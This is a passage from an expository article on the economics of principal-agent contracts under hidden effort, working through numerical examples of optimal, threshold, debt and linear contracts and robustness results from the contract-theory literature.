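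If payments could be negative, she could sell him the project for 4. His net payments would be the rewards minus 4, or (−4, −3, 3). Thorough work would leave him with 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, ordinary work with −1, and doing nothing after buying with −4. So he would buy the project, do thorough work and break even, and she would get 4 whatever the outcome. Limited liability rules out this contract because two of its three payments are negative.

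The textbook solution is to sell the designer the whole project, which would take 4 in cash, but the client could also get the whole surplus by charging him an entry fee equal to his rent. Suppose he paid her 0.5 on signing and she then paid him 3 for a hit. His comparison between thorough and ordinary work would be the same as under (0, 0, 3), he would break even on average, and she would keep 4.

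So far, the client's loss has been entirely the designer's gain, but that depends on the rewards. Thorough work costs her 1.5 more to induce than ordinary work, though it costs the designer only 1 more to do. If it added between 1 and 1.5 to her expected reward, it would raise total surplus but leave her with less than ordinary work would. Suppose a hit were worth 5 to her instead of 7. Ordinary work would then bring in 3 and thorough work about 4.33, with surpluses of 2 and 2.33. After the cheapest payments she would keep 2 from ordinary work and about 1.83 from thorough work, so she would choose ordinary work. Total surplus would be a third of a unit lower than with thorough work because she avoided paying the rent.

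### Why one outcome gets all the money

The contract (0, 0, 3) pays only for a hit. The contract (0, 3, 6) also induces thorough work, but it costs the client 5.5 on average. If she drops the payment of 3 for a modest success, the expected pay for thorough work falls by 0.5, and raising the payment for a hit by 0.6 restores it. Together, these changes cut the expected pay for ordinary work from 4.5 to 3.3. The incentive to be thorough is now stronger at no extra cost to her, so she can reduce the payment for a hit from 6.6 to 3 and still induce thorough work.

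The client should shift pay toward hits because the likelihood ratio of thorough to ordinary work is 5/3 for a hit and only 1/3 for a modest success. If a payment for a hit gives a thorough designer one unit of expected pay, it gives a designer who does ordinary work 3/5 of a unit. A payment for a modest success that is worth the same to the thorough designer would give the other designer 3 units.

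When only two actions are in play, apart from declining, she should put all the money on the outcome with the highest ratio. Call that ratio L. If the intended action i earns an expected T_i, the alternative k earns T_i / L under the same contract, so the incentive inequality becomes

T_i ≥ (c_i − c_k) × L / (L − 1).

The expected payment is this amount or c_i, whichever is larger. For thorough work, L = 5/3 and the cost gap is 1, which gives 2.5 again. For the careful machine repair, L = 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and the cost gap is 20, so the owner pays 60 on average. The owner does this through a bonus of about 67 when the machine runs all year, which leaves the repairer a rent of 30. Because there are only two outcomes and one is worthless, this bonus is equivalent to a linear contract, which pays a fixed share of the reward. The required payment rises quickly as the evidence weakens. For a cost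 gap of 1, the incentive inequality requires an expected payment of 2 when L is 2, but 11 when L is 1.1.

Dütting and colleagues connect the result with statistical inference, since the outcome with the highest ratio is the strongest evidence for the intended action. This connection matters more when the principal does not know the agent's costs. But the ratio does not depend on how often the outcome occurs. Suppose thorough work wins the website a design award one time in a thousand, and ordinary work never does. The cheapest contract pays the designer 2,000 for the award and nothing otherwise. His expected pay is exactly 2, so he earns no rent and the client keeps the full 4. This contract is correct in the model but would be absurd in practice, because it requires a designer who doesn't mind going unpaid 999 times out of 1,000 and a client who knows the odds precisely. If the true chance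 were one in 1,500, the designer would expect about 1.33 for work that costs him 2, and would turn the job down.

With more than two actions, paying for one outcome may not be enough, because the outcome that gives the best evidence against one alternative can be useless against another. The contract may then need several positive payments, but at most n − 1, where n is the number of actions.

### When a better result earns less

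The program does not require pay to rise with the reward. For example, a salesman's month might be worth 0, 5 or 6 to his company. If he shirks, he either loses the account (0) or gets a lucky big order (6). If he works, he nearly always brings in 5.

| | outcome 1 | outcome 2 | outcome 3 | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *reward* | 0 | 5 | 6 | |
| shirking | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| working | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |

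The best monthly outcome is five times as likely if the salesman shirks as if he works, and the middle outcome occurs only if he works. The optimal contract therefore pays 1.25 for the middle outcome and nothing for the other two. A salesman who works expects 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which just covers his cost, and the company keeps the whole surplus, 4.6 − 1 = 3.6.

If pay could never fall as results improved, the company would have to pay 2.5 for both the middle and the best outcome. Its average payment would be 2.25, leaving it 2.35. It could get 3 by paying nothing and letting the salesman shirk, so it would do that instead.

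Such payments can arise even when harder work never lowers the chance of reaching any given level of output. In *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, a salesperson sells nothing without effort, 3 or 12 units with some effort, and 9 or 12 units with full effort. The chance of selling 12 is two in three with either some or full effort. Some effort costs 1 and full effort costs 2. The cheapest way to get full effort is to pay 6 for selling 9 units and nothing for selling 12, because selling 12 does not help distinguish full effort from some effort.

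An optimal contract can still pay less for a better outcome under the stricter monotone likelihood ratio property. The six-outcome example from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* has this property, yet its optimal contract pays nothing for the best outcome, because paying for it would encourage overwork. The contract pays only for the third outcome (about 0.15), the fourth and the fifth, and three positive payments are the most that the example's four actions can require. It induces action 3 at an expected payment of about 2.04. Dütting and colleagues note that this expected payment rises if payments must never fall as rewards rise, or if fewer than three of them can be positive.

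They also warn that a salesman on such a contract could hide or cancel orders. In the 0, 5, 6 example, suppose he can secretly turn a month of 6 into a month of 5. Shirking now earns him 1.25 half the time, or 0.625 on average, while working earns him 1.125 − 1 = 0.125. So he shirks, hides the excess in any month of 6, and leaves the company 1.875 on average, less than it would have kept by paying nothing. The contract was optimal only because the table did not include the action "shirk and hide".

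A principal who suspects that the agent can spoil results can add the condition t_1 ≤ t_2 ≤ … ≤ t_m to each program, but can then induce fewer actions. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* shows that nondecreasing payments can induce an action exactly when no mixture of the other actions stochastically dominates it at a lower average cost. They can always induce an action with the largest surplus, because giving the agent the entire reward satisfies the condition and induces that action, though it leaves the principal with nothing.

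## Paying an agent who dislikes risk

In the linear programs, the agent cares only about his average pay, so the cheapest contract paid 2,000 for a rare design award and nothing otherwise. To model an agent who would refuse such a gamble, economists give him a concave utility function u, under which each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. With u(t) = √t, a sure payment of 50 gives a utility of about 7.1, while a coin toss for 100 or nothing gives an average utility of 5, the same as a sure payment of 25.

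The design award is now far too expensive. A sure payment of 4 gives this agent a utility of 2. To give him the same utility on average through a prize he wins one time in a thousand, the client would have to offer 4 million, at an average cost of 4,000.

A risk-neutral principal loses nothing by bearing risk, so if she could see the agent's action, she would pay him a constant wage and bear all the risk herself. When she can't see it, a constant wage gives him no reason to work. She therefore has to make his pay vary with results and compensate him for that variation, since he won't sign a contract that is worse than his alternative. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016) describes this as a tension between insurance and incentives.

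### The least cost of effort

Suppose a restaurant owner hires a recruiter to find her a chef. The recruiter succeeds with probability 0.8 if he makes an effort and 0.4 if he doesn't. A payment of t gives him utility √t, making an effort lowers his utility by 1, and he can get a utility of 1 elsewhere.

If the owner could see the agent's effort, she would pay him a flat 4, because that leaves him with a utility of √4 − 1 = 1, the least he will accept. If she can't, the payments must make effort raise his expected utility from pay by at least 1, the cost of effort. Effort raises his chance of success by 0.4, so 0.4 × (√t_success − √t_failure) ≥ 1, and the two payments must differ by at least 2.5 in utility.

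Constraints of this kind are awkward to handle when written in terms of money. The payments (6.25, 0) and (12.25, 1) both meet the condition exactly, but their average, (9.25, 0.5), fails because it gives a utility gap of only 2.33. The contracts that induce effort therefore don't form a convex set, so a search could stop at a contract that is cheaper than its neighbours but not the cheapest overall.

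Grossman and Hart removed the difficulty by letting the principal choose utilities instead of wages. Write v_j for the utility the agent gets from his pay after outcome j, and h(v_j) for the wage that provides it, which is v_j² in this example. Let k be the intended action, i any alternative and U the agent's outside utility. (The linear programs used i and k the other way round.) The first step is to find the least cost of each action k:

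- minimise Σ_j F_kj h(v_j)
- subject to Σ_j F_kj v_j − c_k ≥ Σ_j F_ij v_j − c_i for every alternative i
- and Σ_j F_kj v_j − c_k ≥ U.

The last line is the participation constraint. All the constraints are now linear, and h is convex because u is concave, so any contract that is the cheapest among nearby contracts is also the cheapest overall. The second step, choosing among the actions, is the same as for a risk-neutral agent.

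For the recruiter, both constraints hold with equality. If he got more than his outside utility, the owner could lower v_success and v_failure by the same amount without weakening the incentive. A gap wider than 2.5 would only add risk. So v_success − v_failure = 2.5 and 0.8 v_success + 0.2 v_failure = 2, which gives v_success = 2.5 and v_failure = 0. The wage is 6.25 for success and 0 for failure, and the expected wage is 5.

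Hiding the effort thus costs the owner 1. With the same numbers, a risk-neutral recruiter would cost her 2 if she could watch him. If she couldn't, she could pay him 2.5 for success, which would also cost her 2 on average. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved that hiding the effort costs the owner nothing extra with any risk-neutral agent if payments can be negative. If the agent is risk-averse and the owner can observe neither his action nor luck, both would be better off with a contract that depends on the action.

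With square-root utility, the extra cost equals the variance of the agent's utility, which here is 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.5² = 1. This cost falls when results are better evidence of effort. If an idle recruiter succeeded only 20 percent of the time, a utility gap of 1.67 between success and failure would be enough, and the average wage would be 4.44.

The owner can also pay a flat wage of 1 and accept no effort, in which case the recruiter succeeds 40 percent of the time. If a chef is worth S to her, hidden effort is worth paying for when 0.8S − 5 ≥ 0.4S − 1, or S ≥ 10. If she could observe effort, the threshold would be 7.5. At S = 9, she would keep 3.2 with observable effort, 2.2 with hidden effort and 2.6 with no effort. When effort is hidden, she therefore chooses no effort and keeps 0.6 less than if she could observe it. The recruiter's utility is 1 in all three cases, so nobody gains what she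 loses, whereas under limited liability part of the principal's loss went to the agent as rent.

### How pay follows the evidence

The same program gives a formula for every payment. Attach a multiplier λ to the participation constraint and a multiplier μ_i to the incentive constraint against each alternative i. Now raise v_j slightly. The expected wage rises at the rate F_kj / u'(t_j), since 1/u' is the money it takes to provide one more unit of utility. The increase also relaxes the participation constraint, which is worth λF_kj, and changes each incentive constraint, which is worth μ_i(F_kj − F_ij). At the optimum the cost equals the benefit. Dividing by F_kj gives

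1/u'(t_j) = λ + Σ_i μ_i (1 − F_ij/F_kj).

This is the discrete form of a condition that Holmström derived in 1979. It applies wherever the payment is not stuck at a limit.

The left side rises with the payment t_j, so anything that raises the right side raises pay. The first term, λ, is the marginal cost of giving the agent more utility, and on its own it would produce a constant wage. Each μ_i measures how expensive it is to keep the agent from switching to action i, and it is zero if he strictly prefers the intended action to i. The ratio F_ij/F_kj is the probability of outcome j under the alternative divided by its probability under the intended action. If the outcome is more likely under the alternative, the bracket is negative and pay falls.

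In the recruiter's case, 1/u'(t) is 2√t, λ is 4 and μ is 2. For success, the term in brackets is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 1/2, so 2√t = 4 + 2(1/2) = 5 and the wage is 6.25. For failure, it is 1 − 0.6/0.2 = −2, so 2√t = 4 + 2(−2) = 0 and the wage is 0. Without the incentive term, the formula gives a flat wage of 4.

A risk-averse agent's pay usually depends on every outcome that gives evidence of effort. Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) gives an example with two levels of effort and three levels of output. The payments in the last row assume square-root utility, an effort cost of 1 and an outside utility of 2.

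| | low output | middle output | high output |
|---|---|---|---|
| with effort | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| without effort | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 − F_ij/F_kj | −0.25 | −3 | 0.8 |
| payment | 7.84 | 0.35 | 13.27 |

The linear program for a risk-neutral agent would pay only for high output. The risk-averse agent here also gets a moderate wage for low output, which is weak evidence of either effort or idleness, and almost nothing for middle output, which is strong evidence of idleness.

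Holmström finds it surprising that the principal should set pay as a statistician would, as if inferring the agent's action from the outcome. She already knows from her own contract that the agent will work, so she has nothing to infer from the outcome. The evidence matters because the agent compares the pay he can expect from each action when he chooses one.

Stole notes that the principal, here the owner, must commit not to renegotiate the contract. Once the recruiter has done his work, but before anyone knows whether a chef will sign, he and the owner would both prefer to replace the uncertain wage with a sure 4.5. The uncertain wage is worth only a sure 4 to him, and she would save 0.5 on average. But if he expects her to make that offer whether or not he works, he has no reason to work.

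### The first-order approach

An agent who chooses how many hours to work has a continuum of actions, and the principal faces a continuum of incentive constraints. The first-order approach, the calculus shortcut that Mirrlees criticised, replaces them all with one equation, which requires the agent's expected utility to have zero slope at the intended effort a. The pay formula becomes

1/u'(t(x)) = λ + μ f_a(x, a)/f(x, a),

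where f(x, a) is the probability density of result x and f_a is its rate of change as effort increases.

Holmström solved the equation for his machine repairman. The repairman's effort a equals the average time the machine runs, and running times follow an exponential distribution. His utility from an amount of money t is 2√t, and effort lowers his utility by a². For one weight on the repairman's welfare, the best contract pays (1/4 + x/2)² for a running time of x, and he chooses an effort of 1/2. With the same weight and visible effort, he would get a flat 1/4 and choose an effort of 1. Under the best contract for hidden effort, pay rises at an increasing rate with running time, even though he dislikes risk. He still earns 1/16 if the machine breaks down immediately, because short runs are common even after good work.

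Mirrlees objected that zero slope is not enough, because the slope is also zero at a minimum and at a local maximum that is lower than another. A contract that satisfies the equation may therefore leave the agent preferring a quite different level of effort.

*Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* gives an example in which the first-order approach fails. Output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the agent has logarithmic utility and $50,000 of his own. If his alternative to the job is worth −$1,000, the principal can offer a contract that pays nothing until output is fairly close to what she wants. The agent then isn't tempted to reduce his effort slightly, but he is tempted to give up almost entirely. If his alternative is better, she has to pay him more around the intended effort, and he no longer gains by giving up. In the paper's illustrations,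 the approach works whenever the alternative has a positive value.

The older remedy was to assume MLRP and the concavity condition. The agent's expected utility from pay is the utility of the lowest payment, plus each step up in utility multiplied by the chance of reaching it. If pay never falls as output rises, and each of those chances grows more and more slowly with effort, the sum also grows more and more slowly. His expected utility then has a single peak, so a point where its slope is zero must be the maximum.

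Stole explains that the obvious proof of the first-order approach is circular, because it assumes that pay rises with output, a result economists had derived using that same approach. Rogerson avoided this by first requiring only that the slope of the agent's expected utility with respect to effort be zero or positive. This weaker condition is enough to prove that pay rises with output, and he then showed that the slope is exactly zero at the solution.

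These assumptions rule out some ordinary jobs. If output is effort plus random noise, the concavity condition requires larger values of the noise always to be more likely than smaller ones, which excludes the normal distribution. Jewitt's alternative conditions restrict the agent's utility as well as the distribution, and they cover Poisson and gamma distributions for an agent whose aversion to risk doesn't change with his wealth. Mirrlees's own approach, as Ke and Ryan (2018) describe it, restores some of the discarded incentive constraints, which they call "no-jump" constraints, to eliminate the agent's other best responses.

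### Rare, severe penalties

In the pay formula, the bracket 1 − F_ij/F_kj cannot exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. If an outcome is a thousand times as likely without effort as with it, the bracket is −999. Mirrlees showed that the principal can sometimes use such outcomes to come close to the first best.

Suppose output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 1 with effort and 0 without. Effort lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit. The principal pays a fixed wage unless output falls below a cutoff, in which case it imposes a penalty just large enough to make effort worthwhile.

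| cutoff | chance of penalty with effort | chance without effort | penalty, in utility | average loss with effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| −2 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.063 |
| −3 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.024 |
| −4 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 31,900 | 0.009 |

The last column shows the extra utility the principal must add to the fixed wage so that a hard-working agent will sign. As she lowers the cutoff, the penalty grows rapidly but the average loss shrinks towards zero, because very low output becomes overwhelming evidence that the agent was idle. The cost of hidden effort approaches the cost of visible effort but never reaches it. The principal therefore has no best contract, since she could always reduce the cost slightly by lowering the cutoff further.

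A severe penalty is possible only if the agent's utility can fall far below its level at the ordinary wage. If he has square-root utility and no other money, his lowest possible utility is 0, which he gets when he is paid nothing. To threaten him with a loss of 7.4 at the first cutoff, the owner would have to pay an ordinary wage of about 54, though 4 would be enough for the recruiter if the owner could watch him. A minimum payment therefore blocks the scheme if it also limits how far utility can fall. A minimum of zero doesn't limit purely logarithmic utility, because ln t falls without limit as pay t approaches zero. But if the agent has $50,000 in savings, cutting his pay from $50,000 to nothing lowers his utility by only ln 2, or about 0.7.

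For this reason, Holmström's 1979 paper keeps payments within limits, the lower set by the agent's wealth and the upper by the principal's wealth plus the output. The problem can also arise when output isn't normally distributed. Swinkels and Moroni show in *Existence and Non-Existence in the Moral Hazard Problem* that some effort costs leave the principal without a best contract, even when no outcome is overwhelming evidence, if the agent's utility falls to minus infinity at a finite level of wealth, as ln(w) does.

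In his Nobel lecture, Holmström calls the Mirrlees scheme extremely unrealistic. Like the design award, it fails if the parties misjudge the odds of a very rare event. If a hard-working agent's output fell below −3 once in 1,000 times instead of once in about 32,000, he would lose 0.76 on average to the penalty of 759, but his wage includes only 0.024 to cover that loss.

### How little the theory predicts about pay

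Dean notes that with two actions and two outcomes, the agent earns more for the better outcome, and the extra pay is at most the principal's extra reward. With more actions or outcomes, only Grossman and Hart's much weaker result holds in general. Even under the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP), the pay formula's terms for costlier actions can lower pay for the best outcomes.

Pay can fall as output rises, even when effort simply adds to output. Holmström's lecture describes a business that has good years and bad years, so that output clusters around two levels. A result at the lower end of the good-year cluster suggests that the agent slacked in a good year. A smaller result at the upper end of the bad-year cluster suggests that he worked in a bad year, so the best contract pays more for it.

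The shape of the contract also depends on the agent's attitude to risk, which the principal can hardly measure. With normally distributed output and logarithmic utility, *Broad Validity* finds that pay is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, like the payoff of a stock option, as long as the first-order approach is valid. If the agent's risk aversion doesn't change with his wealth, pay rises along a curve instead. Holmström's lecture slides on the Nobel Prize (2018) website describe the model as "of limited use" for predicting the best shape of a contract. Employers in very different trades pay by the piece, and Holmström doubts that the likelihood ratios in all those trades are similar enough to explain this.

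## Choosing between an optimal contract and a simple one

The contract (0, 0, 3) leaves the client 3.5, and no other contract leaves her more. She needed the probabilities and costs in the web designer's table to find it, and the contract has no margin for error. If ordinary work produced a hit 55 percent of the time instead of 50, the designer would get 0.65 after costs from ordinary work and 0.5 from thorough work, so he would do ordinary work and the client would get 2.65.

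Few real contracts look like the output of a linear program. According to Dütting and colleagues, the most common form in practice is the linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the reward. The only other common form they find in the economics literature is debt, in which the principal takes the reward up to a fixed amount and the agent keeps the rest. Many employers also pay a fixed bonus for reaching a target. In each of these contracts, the principal sets only one or two numbers.

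### A bonus above a threshold

A threshold contract pays a fixed bonus if the result reaches a set level and nothing otherwise. The optimal contract (0, 0, 3) has this form, since it pays 3 for a hit and nothing for the other outcomes. To set a bonus for a hit, the client needs to know each action's cost, expected reward and chance of a hit, but not the rest of the table.

Dütting and colleagues prove that a single payment for the top outcome is optimal in three cases:

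- There are only two outcomes.
- The table satisfies MLRP, and the action that the optimal contract induces satisfies the concavity condition.
- The table satisfies MLRP, and costlier actions always have a larger surplus.

The designer's surpluses are 0, 3 and 4, so his table meets the condition on surplus. The proof for that case moves any payment for a lower outcome to the top outcome, scaled to keep the expected pay for the intended action the same. Under MLRP, this lowers the agent's expected pay for less costly actions and raises it for costlier ones. If a costlier action becomes as attractive to the agent as the intended one, the principal can let him switch, because his utility stays the same and she gets the extra surplus. The argument fails in the six-outcome example, where action 4 has a smaller surplus than action 3.

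A threshold also gives the agent a reason to manipulate the outcome. Suppose a salesman gets a bonus of 3 if his monthly sales reach 6. If he has sold 5, he can buy one more unit himself for 1 and gain 2. The company is worse off, because it keeps only 3 after paying the bonus and would have kept 5 if he had missed the target.

Like Holmström's sales quota, the bonus motivates the agent only near the target. *Robust contracting with additive noise* (Carroll and Meng, 2016) studies an agent who sees how lucky he has been before he chooses his effort, and shows that such a model can justify linear pay, which gives him the same incentive at every level of output.

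### Debt

The salesman's trick stops working if his pay can never rise by more than the reward does. Innes (1990) added this rule to the risk-neutral model, and also required that the principal never pay out more than the reward. Under MLRP, the best contract is then debt (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2021, *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?*). The principal takes everything up to a fixed amount D, called the face value, and the agent gets max(r − D, 0). With a face value of 4, the client would take the first 4 that the website earns, which again gives (0, 0, 3).

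Under MLRP, high results are the best evidence of effort, so the principal wants to pay for those. Pay can rise by at most one unit for each extra unit of reward, so she pays the agent nothing for rewards up to D, the face value of the debt, and every unit above it. To set D, she still needs to know how effort changes the chance of each result. Chaigneau and colleagues show that if she also observes other signals of effort, such as a credit rating, those signals can change the face value, but the contract is still debt.

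The optimal contract depends on the shape of the outcome distributions. *The form of incentive contracts* (2012) defines a critical ratio that measures the return to giving the agent incentives in each random state. Debt is optimal if the ratio rises with the state, and a capped bonus is optimal if it falls. A principal who isn't sure whether the ratio rises or falls therefore doesn't know whether to concentrate incentives on high results or on low ones.

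Debt can also reward gambling. If the debt has a face value of 4, the designer keeps nothing from a website certain to earn 4. A website that earns 7 with probability 4/7 and otherwise nothing has the same average earnings, but leaves him an average of 12/7. Even so, debt is optimal in a model by Hébert (2018), cited by Chaigneau and colleagues, in which the entrepreneur can change both the average and the spread of output.

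### A fixed share of the reward

Under a linear contract with share α, the agent gets αR_i − c_i from action i, which is a straight line in α with intercept −c_i and slope R_i. The designer's three lines are 0 for declining, 4α − 1 for ordinary work and 6α − 2 for thorough work. At each share he picks the action whose line is highest, so his payoff follows the upper envelope of the three lines.

| share α | declining | ordinary work | thorough work | client keeps |
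|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 | **0** | −0.5 | 3 |
| 3/8 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 3 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 2 | **2.5** | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | **4** | 0 |

The bold entries show his choice, and he breaks ties in favor of the action the client prefers. He switches from declining to ordinary work at α = 1/4 and from ordinary to thorough work at α = 1/2. In general, the lines for actions i and k cross at α = (c_k − c_i)/(R_k − R_i).

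Raising the designer's share without changing his action only gives him more of the same reward. The client therefore needs to check only the shares at which he switches actions, which here are 1/4 and 1/2. Both leave her 3, so she is indifferent between them, but the designer prefers 1/2 because he gets 1 instead of 0.

Her payoff drops sharply just below a switch and declines slowly above it. At a share of 0.49 she gets 2.04, and at 0.51 she gets 2.94. If she is unsure where the switch to thorough work lies, offering slightly too much is safer than offering slightly too little.

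At a share of 1/2, the payments are (0, 0.5, 3.5). The payment for a hit is 3 more than the payment for a modest success, the same gap as in the optimal contract. The extra 0.5 in both payments accounts for the whole difference between 3 and 3.5, but it doesn't strengthen the incentive to be thorough.

A linear contract also pays for rewards that take no effort. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, the agent can produce a reward of 1 for free or a reward of 3 at a cost of 4/3. The principal could pay him 4/3 only for the higher reward and keep 5/3. A linear contract must give him a share of 2/3 to induce the costly action, because he would get the same share of the free reward. This leaves the principal with only 1. In the machine repair example, a linear contract is optimal because the worse of the two outcomes is worth nothing.

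A fixed share can induce the actions on the envelope and no others. As α rises, the agent moves to actions with higher expected rewards, higher costs and larger surpluses, and at α = 1 he takes the action with the largest surplus. Some actions are not on the envelope at any α. For example, if thorough work cost the designer 1.4 instead of 2, no share would lead him to do ordinary work, although the contract (0, 2, 0) still would.

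The client needs only the expected rewards and the costs for all of this. She doesn't need to know how often each outcome occurs.

### How much a fixed share can lose

In the designer's job, the optimal contract leaves the client 3.5/3, or about 1.17, times as much as the best linear one. Dütting and colleagues ask how large this ratio can get:

- With n actions, the worst-case ratio is n.
- If the highest expected reward is H times the lowest, it grows in proportion to log H.
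- If the highest cost is C times the lowest, it grows in proportion to log C.
- The number of outcomes sets no limit. Even with three outcomes, the ratio can be as large as you like if there are enough actions.

The envelope shows why the ratio can't exceed n. At a switch, the agent is indifferent between two actions, so the principal gets the whole increase in surplus from the costlier one. Her payoff there must be at least as large as that increase. In the designer's job, the surplus rises by 3 at the switch to ordinary work and by 1 at the switch to thorough work, and her payoff is 3 at both. The increases add up to the largest surplus, so that surplus is at most n times her best payoff from a fixed share, and no contract can leave her more than that surplus.

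A family of examples shows that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to n. Each action leads to its own outcome for certain, and for a small number ε,

R_i = 1/ε^(i−1) and c_i = R_i − i + ε(i − 1).

With four actions and ε = 0.1:

| action | reward | cost | surplus | share needed | principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
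| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

To induce action i, a linear contract must give the agent a share of 1 − ε^(i−1), which leaves the principal ε^(i−1) × R_i = 1 whichever action she induces. But she could keep 3.7 by offering 996.3 for a result of 1,000 and nothing for any other result. As ε shrinks, the amount she keeps approaches 4, or n when there are n actions. The linear contract leaves her with less because it also pays generously for a result of 100, so it has to pay even more for 1,000 to stop the agent from choosing the action that produces 100.

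These tables are strange because the result reveals the action, so the agent's choice isn't hidden, and because costs use up nearly all of the higher rewards. Ten actions with ε = 0.1 would need rewards ranging from 1 to a billion. But losses can be large even with a narrower range. With ε = 1/2, eleven actions have rewards from 1 to 1,024, and the ratio is 6.

Dütting and colleagues also reach a ratio of n with three outcomes and a best action that the result usually doesn't reveal. As in the design award example, that action has a tiny chance δ of producing an outcome that no other action can, and the optimal contract pays c_n/δ for that outcome. The linear contract looks bad partly because it is being compared with a contract that hardly anyone would sign.

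Other simple contracts do little better in the worst case. Even if the principal can use any contract whose payments never fall as results improve, including debt contracts and threshold bonuses, the ratio can still approach n − 1.

A linear contract can do much worse than the optimal one only when there are many actions, a wide spread of rewards and a wide spread of costs. Dütting and colleagues think that few, if any, of the most popular versions of the model have all three.

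### When the agent has actions the principal doesn't know about

Under the contract (0, 0, 3), the designer's gimmick, which the client had left out of her table, cut her payoff to 4/3. If she had offered him half the reward instead, he would have earned about 0.92 after costs from the gimmick and 1 from thorough work. He would have stuck with thorough work, and she would have kept 3.

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) considers a principal who knows some of the actions available to the agent but thinks he may have any others as well. She judges a contract by its guarantee, the lowest expected payoff it could leave her whatever the extra actions are. Carroll proves that no contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear one.

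The guarantee of a linear contract can be calculated from the actions the client knows about. Under a half share, the designer can get 1 after costs from these actions. Extra actions can't make him worse off, so he always gets at least 1 after costs, which means his expected pay is at least 1. The client keeps as much as she pays him, so she also gets at least 1. If the designer's share is α, her guarantee is (1 − α)/α times the most he can get, after costs, from the known actions.

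The argument against other contracts uses a graph of payments against rewards. For (0, 0, 3) it goes as follows:

1. Mark the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (7, 3), where the first number is the reward and the second is the payment. Any action's expected reward and expected payment are averages of these, so they lie inside the triangle.
2. The designer can already get 0.5 from thorough work, so he will only take an action that pays at least 0.5 on average. The worst such point for the client is on the left edge of the triangle, at a reward of 7/6. It corresponds to a free action that produces a hit one time in six and otherwise nothing, and it leaves her 0.67.
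3. Treat that edge as a contract. It pays 3/7 of the reward, which is never less than (0, 0, 3) pays, so the designer's known options can't get worse. In fact, he can now get 5/7 from ordinary work.
4. Under this contract, the client keeps 4/3 for every unit she pays, so her guarantee is 4/3 × 5/7, or about 0.95.

For other contracts, the line may include a fixed payment plus a share. Dropping the fixed payment saves the principal money without changing what the agent does.

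Carroll also finds the best share. The principal picks the known action with the largest √R_i − √c_i and offers the agent a share of √(c_i/R_i), which guarantees her (√R_i − √c_i)². For the designer, that action is thorough work, with a share of 0.58.

| contract | client gets if the table is complete | guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3) | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| share of 1/4 | 3 | 0 |
| share of 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
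| share of 0.58 | 2.54 | 1.07 |

Moving from (0, 0, 3) to a share of 0.58 raises the client's guarantee by 0.40 but costs her 0.96 if there are no extra actions. A share of 1/4 is one of the two best linear contracts for the known table, but it guarantees her nothing. The designer gets nothing after costs under that share, so he would switch to any free action that earned him a little, even if it produced almost nothing for her.

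For this reason, Carroll warns against the common practice in applied economics of assuming that the principal knows every action, restricting her to linear contracts for convenience and then finding the best one. The theorem doesn't justify this, because the optimal share under its assumptions is usually different.

It also compares only fixed contracts. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the principal can raise her guarantee by drawing the agent's share at random and announcing it before the agent acts. The gain can be arbitrarily large. Every contract she might draw is still linear, so the result refutes the case for one fixed percentage without weakening the case for linear pay. Randomising helps only if the draw can't influence which extra actions the agent has.

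### When the principal knows only the expected rewards

Dütting and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a principal who knows every action, its cost and its expected reward, but not the outcome probabilities. They assume that the worst outcome is worth nothing. A contract's guarantee is now the principal's lowest payoff over all probability tables with those expected rewards, and a linear contract again has the highest guarantee.

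In the designer's job, a linear contract leaves the client 3 whatever the probabilities are, as long as the expected rewards are 0, 4 and 6, but her payoff from (0, 0, 3) depends on the probabilities. Suppose ordinary work produces a hit with probability 4/7 and otherwise no website, so its expected reward is still 4. Under (0, 0, 3), the designer then gets 0.71 from ordinary work and 0.5 from thorough work, so he chooses ordinary work and the client gets 2.29. She could raise the bonus to about 3.82, which would induce thorough work under any table with these expected rewards, but she might be left with only 2.73.

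The proof finds a bad table for any nonlinear contract. The straight line from the payment for the worst outcome to the payment for the best is itself a contract, a fixed amount plus a share, and it induces some action i. In the nonlinear contract, the payment for some middle outcome lies off this line.

If that payment is below the line, suppose that action i produces only the two extreme outcomes, while the other actions produce the middle outcome as often as their expected rewards allow. Action i then pays the agent the same as it would on the line, and the other actions pay him no more than they would on it, so he still chooses i and the principal gains nothing from the lower payment. If the payment is above the line, suppose instead that action i produces the middle outcome and the others produce only the extremes. The agent still chooses i, and the principal pays more for it than she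 would on the line. In both cases the original contract does no better than the line, and the line without its fixed amount does better still. A contract that pays more for the worst outcome than for the best needs a separate argument, which shows that it does no better than paying nothing.

It is hard to think of a principal with exactly this knowledge. If she learned the expected rewards from past jobs, she probably saw the individual results too, and so knows something about the probabilities.

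### Whether this justifies linear pay

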